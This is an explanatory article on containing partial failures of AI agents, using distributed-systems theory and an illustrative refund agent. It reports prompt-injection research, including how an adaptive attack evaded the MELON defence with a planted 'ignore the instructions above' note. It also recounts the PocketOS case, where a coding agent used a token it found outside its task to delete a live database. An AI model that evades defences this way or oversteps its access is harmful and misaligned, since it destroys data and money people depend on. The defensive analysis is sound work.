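# Keeping AI agents safe when their data, identities or reasoning become unreliable

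## What it means for an AI agent to fail in part

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model repeatedly chooses and carries out actions through software tools to reach a goal. Shops and software companies, among others, let agents answer customers, change code and move money. The model only produces text, and some of that text consists of tool calls, each a request to outside software such as a database query or a payment. The program around the model executes each call and returns the result to the model. If no person approves each call, a fault in the agent, or in anything it depends on, can cause a long series of wrong actions before anyone notices.

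Containment and graceful degradation are two older engineering ideas that apply to partial failure. Containment means using limits to keep a fault from spreading or doing more than a bounded amount of harm. Graceful degradation means giving up some function in a planned way so that the most important properties still hold. Engineers developed much of both for distributed systems, which are networks of many machines where one part often fails while the rest keep running. Agents fail in much the same way, with some important differences.

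### The agent's loop

*Agentic Systems*, a chapter of a university computer science text, quotes a common definition of an agent as a system that "perceives its environment, reasons about it, and acts to achieve goals". In practice, an agent runs in a loop. The surrounding program gathers the model's instructions, the user's message and the results of earlier tool calls into a text for the model to work from. The model writes some reasoning and chooses a tool call. The program executes the call and adds the result to the text. The loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or something stops it.

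Suppose a shop runs such an agent to handle refunds (all figures are illustrative). The agent reads customer messages and an order database, decides which claims to pay and calls a payment tool. It issues 10 refunds a minute around the clock, averaging $40 each, for a total of $400 a minute or $576,000 a day. The payment tool accepts up to 20 calls a second, or 1,200 a minute, which is 120 times the agent's normal rate. At the tool's limit, refunds of average size would total $48,000 a minute.

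Three things in this loop can degrade: the agent's inputs, the identities it relies on, and its written reasoning. The inputs include messages, query results and notes the agent has kept from earlier runs, and they can go stale or be false from the start. According to the chapter, every such note "persists imperfectly and risks misleading the next run". The identities include the agent's own credential, which is the key the payment tool uses to recognise it, as well as the customers' logins and the names under which other agents send it messages. A thief can steal a credential. The written reasoning is the text the model writes before it acts, which a supervisor can read to see why the agent paid a claim, but it can stop matching the choice it accompanies. The agent may keep issuing 10 refunds a minute during any of these failures.

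### Why a dead service looks like a slow one

Partial failure is a state in which some parts of a system have failed while others keep running, often without detecting the failure. In *A Note on Distributed Computing*, Waldo, Wyant and colleagues (1994) made it central to their argument against a then-popular plan to make a call to another machine look to the programmer exactly like a call inside a single program. They conceded that better technology might one day hide the slowness of remote calls, but argued that it could not hide partial failure. On one machine, a crash either takes down everything that was working together or is visible to the operating system. Across a network, one machine or link can fail while the others continue, and no common authority can find out which component broke and inform the rest.

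The refund agent is in this position whenever it requests a $40 payment and gets no reply. The request may have been lost on the way, so that no money moved. The tool may have made the payment, but its reply was lost. Or the tool may be busy and will pay in a minute. The agent can't tell these cases apart from the missing reply alone. *AI Agents Are Just Distributed Systems Now* (Munaf, 2026) makes the general point that when a tool-using agent's operation times out, its outcome is unknown.

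Guessing that a timed-out request has failed can lead to duplicate requests. Waldo and colleagues describe an imaginary programmer who grows tired of time-outs and changes his program to retry each request until it succeeds. The time-outs almost disappear, but he then finds that some requests have gone through "two, three, four, or more times". He blames the vendor of the queue that carries the requests, but the queue cannot recognise duplicates because its interface has no place for a request number. At the refund shop, the same retry loop would leave a customer with $160 instead of $40.

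An agent can detect a missing message by waiting, provided that message delays and differences between working clocks have known limits. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) shows how long to wait. Let μ be the maximum time needed to generate and deliver a message, and τ the maximum difference between any two working clocks. If a working sender begins generating a message by time T on its own clock, the message must arrive by T + μ + τ on the receiver's clock. If nothing has arrived by then, the receiver may assume that nobody sent it.

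All of this depends on there being a μ. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) showed what happens without one. It assumes a network that delivers every message correctly, but with no limit on delay and no synchronised clocks. Time-outs are therefore unavailable, and a process cannot tell a dead peer from a very slow one. Under those conditions, no protocol can guarantee that a group of processes will ever reach a joint decision if even one of them may stop unannounced. The paper adds that such problems may still be soluble in practice, and real systems do have clocks and use time-outs. But a payment service on its busiest day has no firm μ, so any time-out the shop picks is a guess about how slow a working service can get, and sometimes that guess will be too low.

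### Crashes, and components that keep answering

In the failures described so far, a component at worst stops responding. Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, call this a crash failure, which happens roughly when a process that has been working correctly stops too early and does not recover. A Byzantine fault is worse because the component keeps responding but gives wrong, inconsistent or malicious answers.

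The term "Byzantine failure" comes from Lamport and colleagues, who imagined generals camped around a city, able to communicate only by messenger, with traitors among them. Suppose a commander orders the first of two lieutenants to attack, and the second lieutenant tells the first that the commander ordered a retreat. The first lieutenant can't tell whether the second is lying or the commander gave two different orders, because he would receive the same messages in either case. With unsigned messages, coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals in total, so three generals cannot cope with one traitor. The same bound applies to voting among replicas. Voting can ensure that all the working machines use the same input, but not that the input is right, and this limit matters a good deal for agents.

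Many designers avoid the extra work of handling incorrect responses by assuming that a computer "may fail to respond but will never respond incorrectly". Lamport and colleagues reject that assumption only for systems that need extremely high reliability. For an AI agent, it is a poor assumption even in an ordinary setting such as a shop, because a stale database still returns rows, a thief with a stolen key can send well-formed requests, and a model that has misread a message can still write a refund order.

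Engineers have three terms for components that fail in ways that are easier to handle. A fail-fast component detects its own fault, signals it and stops. *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (Gray, 1985) describes how Tandem Computers built software this way, with processes that routinely check their inputs, intermediate results and outputs. For example, when a print spooler process finds a fault, it stops, and its twin takes over and retries the operation. In the error logs of several dozen systems, only one of 132 software faults caused the twin to fail as well.

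A fail-silent component gives a correct answer or none, and sends no notice when it fails. Waldo and colleagues describe what happened when file servers crashed on NFS, Sun's network file system. Under the usual setting, programs waited until the server came back, so a single crash could freeze many workstations, including some with no apparent connection to that server. The alternative setting returned errors, and programs not written to handle them could corrupt their own files. Silence does no damage by itself, but somebody has to decide what other components do while it lasts. Silence also doesn't prove that a component has stopped. Sabel and Marzullo (1994), in *Simulating Fail-Stop in Asynchronous Distributed Systems*, note that the textbook model in which components halt cleanly and detectably cannot be implemented where delays have no limit.

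When a fail-safe component fails, it leaves the system in a safe state, which is one the system can remain in without causing further harm. A railway signal that shows red when it loses power is fail-safe. A component that fails fast is not necessarily fail-safe. For example, an aircraft engine controller that shut down at the first odd reading would be fail-fast but unsafe.

### What still holds when the assumptions break

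A fault-tolerant system is guaranteed to behave correctly as long as the number and kind of failures stay within assumed limits. Within those limits, fault tolerance can work very well. Gray collected seven months of failure reports from more than 2,000 Tandem systems and estimated that they had suffered about 50,000 hardware faults, of which fewer than one in a thousand interrupted service. Most outages had other causes. Excluding those from new products that were still settling in, he attributed 42% to system administration and 25% to software.

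*Graceful Degradation Via Versions* (Zhou, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2007) proposes graceful degradation as a complement to fault tolerance, for failures beyond a system's limits. In those cases a fault-tolerant system either stops or operates incorrectly, and spare copies are little help when one software bug strikes every machine running the same program. *Using Architectural Properties to Model System-Wide Graceful Degradation* (Shelton and Koopman, 2002) describes graceful degradation as shedding non-critical features while preserving the critical ones. Zhou and colleagues also ask for a definition of correct behaviour in the degraded state, because any system could claim to degrade gracefully if it only had to keep running.

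*Specifying graceful degradation* (Herlihy and Wing, 1991) proposed a way to write such definitions. The designer lists the constraints that the environment normally satisfies and attaches a specification to each set of constraints that might still hold. The full set gets the preferred specification, and weaker sets get looser ones, which permit behaviour that is "undesired but tolerated". Suppose the refund agent has two constraints: its payment records are current, and the payment tool responds. When both hold, the agent pays every valid claim once, within a minute. If the tool responds but the records are not current, it may leave valid claims waiting but must still not pay any of them twice. If the records are current but the tool does not respond, it accepts claims without paying them yet. If neither holds, it only acknowledges messages. The shop has decided beforehand that customers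 may wait longer as constraints fail, but that no claim may be paid twice.

Herlihy and Wing illustrate their method with crashes, network splits, timing errors (such as reading a value too soon after someone wrote it), conflicts between simultaneous users, and security breaches (such as a program gaining powers it should not have). These examples correspond well to failures in an agent's inputs and identities, but none involves a component whose account of its own decisions has become unreliable.

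### How far the comparison carries

AI agents face the same crashes and delays as other distributed systems, because their tool calls are usually remote calls. They also face network splits, in which an agent can still reach the payment tool, for example, but not the order database. Concurrency causes problems for them too. In *Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes watching two instances of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, work on one project in separate copies of its files. Each created a database migration, a file that changes a database's structure, and numbered it 267. The designs differed, and the second file silently overwrote the first. He recognised this as a lost update, a fault that database engineers have dealt with since the 1970s. This is one anecdote, but any two writers that don't coordinate can cause the same fault, whether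 or not they are AI agents.

The comparison is weaker when an agent's output is wrong but looks right. Gray's fail-fast processes depend on checks, and a check needs a detectable sign of error. A program can reject a refund of minus $40, or one larger than the order. But a $40 refund to a customer who never returned the goods passes both checks, and the model will write a fluent justification for it. A conventional program can also produce a plausible wrong number, but it does not usually produce a justification as well.

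Agents also improvise when something fails. When a payment tool returns an error for a refund, an ordinary program takes whichever branch its programmer wrote for that error. An agent receives the error as more text and chooses a next step. It might wait and try again, issue store credit instead, or split the refund in two to get under the limit that caused the error. Sometimes that is what the shop would want, but sometimes it defeats the purpose of the error. The designer of an agent can't write out its responses to a fault in advance, as the designer of a conventional component can, and can be sure only of which tools the agent can use. The agent's freedom to choose is one reason standard recovery methods, such as restarting and retrying, suit agents poorly.

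### Three failures at the refund shop

Each refund marks the order as settled and records the payment in a ledger in a single step. Suppose that one morning the copy of the ledger that the agent reads stops updating at 09:00, while the order records stay current. At 10:00 the agent pays a $40 claim, and at noon the customer asks when the money will reach her bank. The agent finds a settled order with no payment against it, treats the payment as missing and sends another $40, all without any component reporting an error.

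Zhou and colleagues warn of this problem in storage systems, where taking the newest available version of every record can produce a combination that never existed. They propose falling back on an older view in which the records are consistent with each other. That would not be enough here, because the order was still open and unpaid at 09:00, so an agent working from that view would also pay again. Their specifications cover only queries, and they say that allowing updates in a degraded state "raises challenging issues". An agent acts on what it reads, so an out-of-date answer can lead it to make a second payment.

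In the identity failure, someone copies the agent's credential and calls the payment tool directly. The agent itself still works properly, reading correct records and issuing 10 sound refunds a minute. The tool can't distinguish the thief's calls from the agent's, so it accepts both until they total 20 a second. A supervisor who watches only the agent sees nothing wrong.

In the last case, the ledger is current and the credential is safe, but the agent has begun to approve almost any claim in which the customer threatens to dispute the charge with a bank. The agent never mentions the threats in its written reasoning, and instead cites the shop's policy on damaged goods, with the right order number each time. The supervisor reads fifty of these explanations and judges every refund acceptable.

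## Why preventing failures is not enough

The refund shop can't count on preventing all three failures every time, even if it takes sensible steps like monitoring its databases more closely, guarding its credentials better and buying a more reliable model. The case for containment has three premises. No known safeguard stops every harmful action. Agents take many actions, so even a small chance of harm on each one adds up. And agents act faster than people respond, so much of the damage may be done before anyone steps in. If all three hold, the shop should expect some harm and set a limit on it in advance.

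Most of the evidence about safeguards comes from work on prompt injection, in which a model wrongly follows text in its inputs as an instruction. For example, a dishonest customer might end a complaint to the refund agent with a fake notice from head office ordering a refund of everything on the account. Researchers call an injection indirect when it reaches the agent through outside material, such as an email, a web page or a tool's output, rather than through the user's own request.

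### An attacker who adapts to the defence

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its developer's rules. Most of the defences' inventors had reported that almost no attacks got through, but they had typically tested against fixed collections of known attacks or automated attacks not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues used automated attacks that generated a text, scored how well it worked against the defended model, kept the promising versions and tried again. One attack used gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would alter the model's output. Another trained a language model to write better attacks, and a third generated variations with a genetic algorithm. The team also held a competition in which more than 500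 people attacked by hand.

The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Spotlighting, for example, uses special markers to show the model which text to trust. On AgentDojo, a public set of everyday agent tasks, the standard attacks beat it as rarely as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search beat it more than 95% of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% with the standard attacks to 96% with the adaptive search. The adaptive attacks were also tested on four detectors, which are separate models that screen text for signs of an attack. They got past three of the detectors more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time.

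An attacker who knows how a defence works can use that knowledge to evade it. For example, a defence called MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless one to summarise the tool results. If the second run makes the same tool calls as the first, they must have come from the tool results rather than the user, so MELON raises an alarm. The search attack evaded this check by adding a note that told any system only summarising the text to ignore the instructions above. The injection then took effect only in the first run, and it succeeded 95% of the time.

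These figures are for a determined attacker with plenty of computing power. In the detector tests, the attacker could also see the detector's confidence score, which a shop would not show to customers. Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing the defences with one another, because each was tested differently. They still consider detectors a "useful—but limited" part of a broader defence, because detectors stop unsophisticated attacks. But a failure rate near zero on a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who can adapt. People adapted better than the software did. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded every time.

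### How the 2026 models hold up

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a large public competition that began in late 2025, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. In each of 41 scenarios, the attacker controlled one piece of text that the agent would read, such as a marketing email. An attempt usually succeeded only if the agent did something specific and harmful, such as marking an urgent contract email as read, and its final answer showed no sign of this. Participants succeeded 8,648 times. Every model was vulnerable, with attackers succeeding in 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and up to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition, so the attackers did not seem to be running out of ideas.

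Competitors could read the whole preceding conversation and knew which tool call to target. Real attackers rarely know that much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The organisers have since repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

Newer models do much better. In July 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 5 in its system card, a report on safety tests that accompanies a new model. One test used 1,130 attacks from a later round of the competition, chosen because they worked on many models. Against Opus 5, an attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time with 15. With 15 attempts, the success rate was 5.5% against the previous version, Opus 4.8; 16.5% against Muse Spark, which did best among other companies' models; and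 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran this comparison itself, and nobody wrote the attacks specifically for Opus 5.

Anthropic also tested Opus 5 with an automated attacker that had practised on earlier models in the same 40 coding scenarios. The attacker made 200 attempts at each scenario. When Opus 5 reasoned before acting, only 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Adding probes that inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts reduced the success rate to 0.18% and the number of scenarios with a successful attack to 4.

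Anthropic's browser test is the strongest evidence against the claim that no safeguard is complete. The test used professional testers' attacks, with ten attempts in each of 129 simulated environments. The attacks succeeded 3.70% of the time against Opus 5 alone, but none succeeded when it was protected by both the probes and a second safeguard that blocks dangerous tool calls. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* described this as a possible solution, in one setting, to the biggest security flaw in AI agents. But 129 environments is a limited sample. If each environment is treated as one independent trial, a system with a true failure rate of 2.3% would still show no failures about one time in twenty.

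Results also depend heavily on who writes the test. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that indirect attacks, which reach an agent through outside material it reads, succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna (TechRepublic, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, 2026). Anthropic's comparison put the three models in the opposite order, with attacks on Luna, the weakest, succeeding 43.9% of the time within 15 attempts. For the later GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI's own robustness figures are 99.99% for direct attacks and 97.13% for indirect ones (Cross, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, 2026).

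Two academic tests from late 2026 found higher rates. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) hid instructions in technical documents that models used to produce compliance records. The injections succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5, compared with about 0.3% in Anthropic's coding test. Attacks that tried to override the model's instructions never worked, and attempts to extract data worked 2% of the time, so other kinds of injection must have succeeded much more often. *INFUSE* (2026) reports an average success rate across its undefended models of 19.6% when a language model judged the attacks, or 15.4% when a set of fixed rules did. The security company PromptArmor, which sells protection against such attacks, claims in *FrontierBreach* to have successfully attacked leading models from every provider.

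Training a model on more known attacks does not reliably protect it against new ones. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained copies of a small model on successful attacks from two automated tools, one of which had found 7,132 attacks and the other 4,282. The model trained on the larger collection did worse against new attacks. At its worst, 19 of 40 attacks succeeded against it, compared with 11 of 40 for the other model. The researchers think the first tool had mostly reworded a few tricks. Forty hard cases are a small sample, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four comparisons.

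### Whether anyone expects to eliminate it

According to Superalign, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has warned that developers may never fully solve prompt injection inside the model, because current models can't reliably separate data from instructions when both reach them as text. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, The Decoder reports. Anthropic calls prevention one of its highest priorities, and its products combine several safeguards so that an attack has to get past more than one. Microsoft also uses spotlighting alongside other tools, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, which reports that AI companies more generally pair prevention with detection and with measures to reduce the impact of successful attacks.

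In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier calls preventing prompt injection "impossible in the general case", though he agrees that developers are getting much better at specific cases. A reader replied that the paper he relied on was about jailbreaks and did not prove prevention impossible, and that a model with a different architecture might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. The reader has a point, because the failure of past defences does not prove that none can work. But even if prevention is possible in principle, containment is still needed because nobody has a general safeguard today, and neither the NCSC nor OpenAI is promising one.

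Prompt injection is also only one way an agent can fail. A model that ignored every injected instruction would still pay the $40 claim a second time if it relied on a ledger that stopped updating at 09:00, and it could not stop a thief who calls the payment tool directly.

### Small chances and many actions

Let p be the chance that any one action is harmful, and n the number of actions. If the actions are independent, so that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all of them are harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one harmful action is therefore

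1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The refund agent makes 14,400 payments a day. If 1 in 10,000 is harmful (an illustrative figure, like all the shop's numbers), the chance of at least one harmful payment in a day is 1 − 0.9999¹⁴⁴⁰⁰, or about 76%. An agent ten times as reliable would reduce this to 13% a day, but the chance over 30 days would still be about 99%. Even an agent that takes only 20 actions a day, at the original rate of 1 in 10,000, has a 52% chance of at least one harmful action in a year.

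The shop would need a failure rate of about 1 in 520 million refunds to keep the chance of any harmful refund in a year to 1%. It could never confirm that rate by testing. Showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below p takes roughly 3/p independent trials without a failure, which here means about 1.6 billion refunds, or 300 years of the agent's normal work.

Real failures are not independent. The table shows how far the success rates measured in the injection tests differ from those the formula would predict from a single attempt. The Claude Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the others come from Anthropic's system card.

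| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The measured rates are lower because some scenarios are easy to break and others hard, and further attempts at a hard one add little to the rate. Suppose the shop's harmful refunds come in batches of 144, one batch every hundred days on average, because a single fault affects many claims at once. The rate is still 1 in 10,000. The chance of at least one harmful refund on a given day falls from 76% to about 1%, but a bad day now brings 144 wrong payments, worth $5,760 in total. The long-run average remains 1.44 harmful refunds a day, because it does not depend on whether the failures are independent.

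At $40 each, 1.44 wrong refunds a day cost the shop $57.60 out of $576,000, which it could easily write off. Its main risk is a long run of harmful actions, and how long a run lasts depends on how quickly someone or something stops it.

### Faster than people respond

A person who spends 30 seconds checking each refund can check two a minute. Keeping up with the agent's 10 a minute would take five people on duty at all times, and keeping up with the payment tool's maximum of 1,200 a minute would take 600. The shop's supervisor reads only a sample, as most supervisors would, and so learns of most harmful payments after they are made, if at all.

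*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 30 specialists, who concluded that an agent may act faster than a person could review. They also concluded that a human overseer needs the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and a procedure to follow. A supervisor who has a stop button but sees only the agent's own confident explanations has only part of what she needs. These conclusions are expert judgement rather than measurement, but individual cases support them. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes how researchers at Salt Labs sent disguised program code in an email to Manus, a general-purpose agent. Manus warned the account's owner about the email only after running the code. The company has since fixed the flaw.

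Harm and discovery can happen on very different timescales. An agent's deletion of data at the software company PocketOS reportedly took nine seconds, while a false police tip went unnoticed at Anthropic for 72 days. The exposure window is the time from the first harmful action until the agent can no longer act, so it includes the time it takes to notice as well as the time it takes to intervene. If every action in the window is harmful, then

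loss = action rate × exposure window × loss per action.

Suppose the refund agent starts paying only false claims, and the shop needs 30 minutes to notice and stop it. At the normal rate of 10 refunds a minute, at $40 each, the shop loses $12,000. If a thief with the agent's credential runs the payment tool at its maximum of 1,200 refunds a minute, the shop loses $1.44 million in the same time. Even if the shop stopped the thief in nine seconds, 180 refunds worth $7,200 would already have gone out.

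This formula doesn't include p, the chance of failure, so the shop can calculate the most it could lose in half an hour without knowing how likely a theft is or which fault will come next. It must use the maximum rate the tool allows, not the agent's usual rate, and the most that one action can cost. A thief has no reason to keep to $40 refunds, and if the tool accepts larger ones, the loss grows in proportion.

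### The same argument in computer security

Computer security researchers developed an older form of this argument, called intrusion tolerance. They designed systems to remain secure as a whole even after an intrusion, rather than aiming to keep every intruder out. One approach uses redundancy, with several machines doing the same work and voting so that a few compromised machines can't decide the outcome. The other detects intrusions and reacts to them.

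Redundancy offers less protection when the machines are AI agents. Voting helps only if most of the agents are sound, and one piece of text may mislead them all. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on models from several families. For example, three refund agents built on different companies' models might all believe the same false notice from head office and vote to pay.

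In May 2026, six government agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, including the NCSC, applied similar reasoning to agents. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, they advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to plan for it by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices, tests and standards have matured. The agencies still want prevention, including filters for injected instructions, but they expect control of an agent's inputs only to "partially mitigate" common risks.

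The agencies argue largely from invented scenarios. In one, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's privileges. The attacker can then alter contracts and approve payments, and the records look legitimate because they list every action under the trusted agent's name. The scenario illustrates why the agencies distrust a plan that depends on keeping attackers out of every minor tool, but it is not evidence of how often such attacks happen.

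They also recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. It's unclear whether the refund agent qualifies. A single $40 refund is low-risk, but the agent's credential is not, because it can issue 1,200 of them a minute.

### Where prevention is the better investment

Prevention reduces the number of incidents, which containment alone does not do. The shop's expected yearly loss is the number of incidents multiplied by the loss from each, so halving either one saves the same amount, and the shop should start with whichever is cheaper to halve. Prevention works better for small, scattered errors, because an alarm is unlikely to catch one or two wrong refunds among 14,400 and there is no long run of harm to cut short. A better model or a clearer refund policy would directly reduce the $57.60 daily loss.

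For the stolen credential, however, limiting the loss from each theft would save more than halving the number of thefts. If the shop suffers one theft every two years, at $1.44 million each, it loses an average of $720,000 a year. Better protection that halved the number of thefts would save $360,000 a year. Lowering the payment tool's limit to 20 refunds a minute, still twice what the agent needs, would take the shop very little time. It would cut the loss from each theft to $24,000 and save $708,000 a year.

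Prevention can also stop an agent from doing its job. In one test that Help Net Security describes, a detector called PromptGuard blocked most attacks by discarding every document it flagged, including the data the agent needed. While under attack, the agent completed only about 16% of its users' tasks. At the refund shop, a filter like that would leave customers waiting for their refunds.

The improvement in recent models helps most against attackers who don't pick specific targets. Anthropic points out that a single text on a public web page can reach every agent that reads the page, so the attacker doesn't have to choose one. Such an attacker usually gets one attempt at each agent and no feedback, so a model that resists known tricks will defeat most of these attacks. Against this threat, a model upgrade may be the best security purchase available. It helps less against someone who targets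 the shop and can keep sending complaints until one works, although every failed attempt gives the shop another chance to notice. Attackers can also use better models themselves. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that highly capable models are especially good at working in groups to write injections, and suggests that leading models might remain vulnerable as attacks improve alongside them.

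Some harms are complete after a single action. If an agent publishes customers' card details or deletes the only copy of a database, the loss per action in the loss formula is the entire loss, so shortening the exposure window doesn't reduce it. For such harms, prevention works better than any plan to detect and stop the agent. Controls outside the model can provide that prevention. An agent with no access to card details can't publish them, whatever text it reads, and a deletion that waits for a person's approval can't happen in nine seconds. The six agencies recommend human approval before actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse, and say the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are.

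## Limiting in advance what the agent can damage

The shop can set most of these controls before the agent handles its first claim. It lists every action the agent can take, ranks the actions by how much harm they could do and how hard they are to undo, removes those the task doesn't need, and enforces limits on the rest outside the model. The list comes first because the shop can't limit an action it doesn't know about. The agent at PocketOS did its damage through access the company didn't know the agent had.

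### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and customer records. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to Friday, 24 April 2026. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted before anyone had recovered the data. Railway, which hosted the database, responded a few days later with Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Each side had reasons to blame the other, but they agree on the main events.

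The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in staging, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes, when it came across a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, which required an access token. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says he didn't know it could also delete volumes. The agent sent Railway a single request, and Railway's system immediately deleted the volume and the live database with it, without requiring confirmation. By Crane's account, this took nine seconds.

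The most recent backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild those records from payment histories, calendars and emails. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, according to *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026).

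Written instructions had not prevented any of this. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it quoted a rule against running destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user asks for them. The rule, as quoted, did not mention storage volumes. The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but the guess is consistent with what the agent did.

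Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about how much protection Railway offered. Crane wrote that every token had full powers and that Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume itself. Abdelwahab replied that customers could already create tokens limited to one project, but conceded that the steps for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. He also said that Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable. On the Monday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) described the recovery as apparently complete. The site had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Railway's dashboard had always delayed deletions by 48 hours so customers could change their minds, but its programming interface, which the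 agent used, had not. Railway has since added the delay there too.

Some readers told Crane that he had given the agent too much access. "Didn't give it access, it found it," he replied, according to the Australian Computer Society (ACS). For anyone trying to limit an agent, access it can find matters as much as access it is given. Similar reports have followed, including Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

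### Listing and ranking what the agent can reach

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, advises its customers to assume that an agent can do anything its permissions allow. The PocketOS case is a reason to also include anything allowed by any credential the agent can read. At the refund shop, someone has to search the files, settings and logs the agent can open for keys, and list everything each key permits, regardless of why it was created. Most organisations need a list like this, since 74% of those in a survey cited by SANS's *AI Beyond Prompts* (2026) were already running agents that need credentials.

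OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) offers three measures for judging how well an agent has been limited. The reachable surface is everything the agent can read, change or contact. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible when the controls are working. The maximum completed effect is the worst outcome the agent can produce before an independent person or system has to make another decision. Suppose an agent reads customer files and drafts replies, and a person approves each reply before it goes out. Approval limits what the agent can send in those replies, but the agent has already read the files, and their contents might still get out another way.

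For the refund agent, an (illustrative) list might look like this:

| Action within reach | Worst result of one call | Can the shop reverse it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an order | One customer's details leak | No | Keep, for the current claim only |
| Pay a refund | The shop loses the amount paid | Sometimes, if the recipient cooperates | Keep, with limits |
| Email a customer | A false promise or a leak | Partly | Keep, only to the address on the order |
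| Export the customer list | Every customer's details leak | No | Remove |
| Delete all orders, using an old administrator's key in a settings file | The shop loses its records | Only from a backup | Remove the key |

The last row is the PocketOS case, which a list of the agent's official tools would have left out. Ranking by reversibility also gives higher priority to some actions that lose little money. Leaking an address may cost the shop less than a wrong refund, but it can't be undone.

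### Removing what the task does not need

Least privilege means giving a component only the access it needs for its current task. Removing access is more dependable than checking each use of it, because no check has to work when the component makes a call.

Unneeded access tends to return, though, because broad permissions let a developer get a program running without working out exactly what it needs. Abdelwahab says the account-wide token at PocketOS came from taking the easiest path. An AWS tool described by the Cloud Security Alliance can help by reading a program's code and drafting permissions for it, but AWS warns that the drafts tend towards permissions that work rather than the fewest possible. Access can also grow without any decision by the shop. OpenAI points out that an update may let a read-only connector change data, and recommends blocking new actions until the connector's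 owner has reviewed them. How long each credential should last is a separate question, which matters most after a theft.

### Checking each tool call

Some dangerous actions, such as paying refunds, have to remain available because they are part of the agent's job. A default-deny rule blocks every tool call that developers have not expressly allowed. They then only have to identify the useful actions, which is much easier than foreseeing all the harmful ones.

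Brooker's January 2026 post *Agent Safety is a Box* describes how to build such limits. The agent runs in a closed environment with one exit, a gateway that checks each call against the rules before passing it on. The gateway is ordinary software, so it gives the same answer to the same request no matter what text the model has read. Brooker thinks careful prompting makes an agent succeed more often but can't make it safe, because people use agents for their ability to improvise. He works for AWS, which sells a gateway of this kind, but his argument doesn't depend on who makes the gateway.

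His example is a refund agent. If the gateway allows only one refund per order, and never more than the purchase price, the shop can work out the most it could lose, whatever prompt injection the agent encounters. The sample code in his post is looser and allows any single refund under $500. To apply the stricter rule, the gateway must look up the price and any earlier refund itself, in records it can trust. If it relies on the agent's figures and the agent has misread the order, the check will use the same wrong figures.

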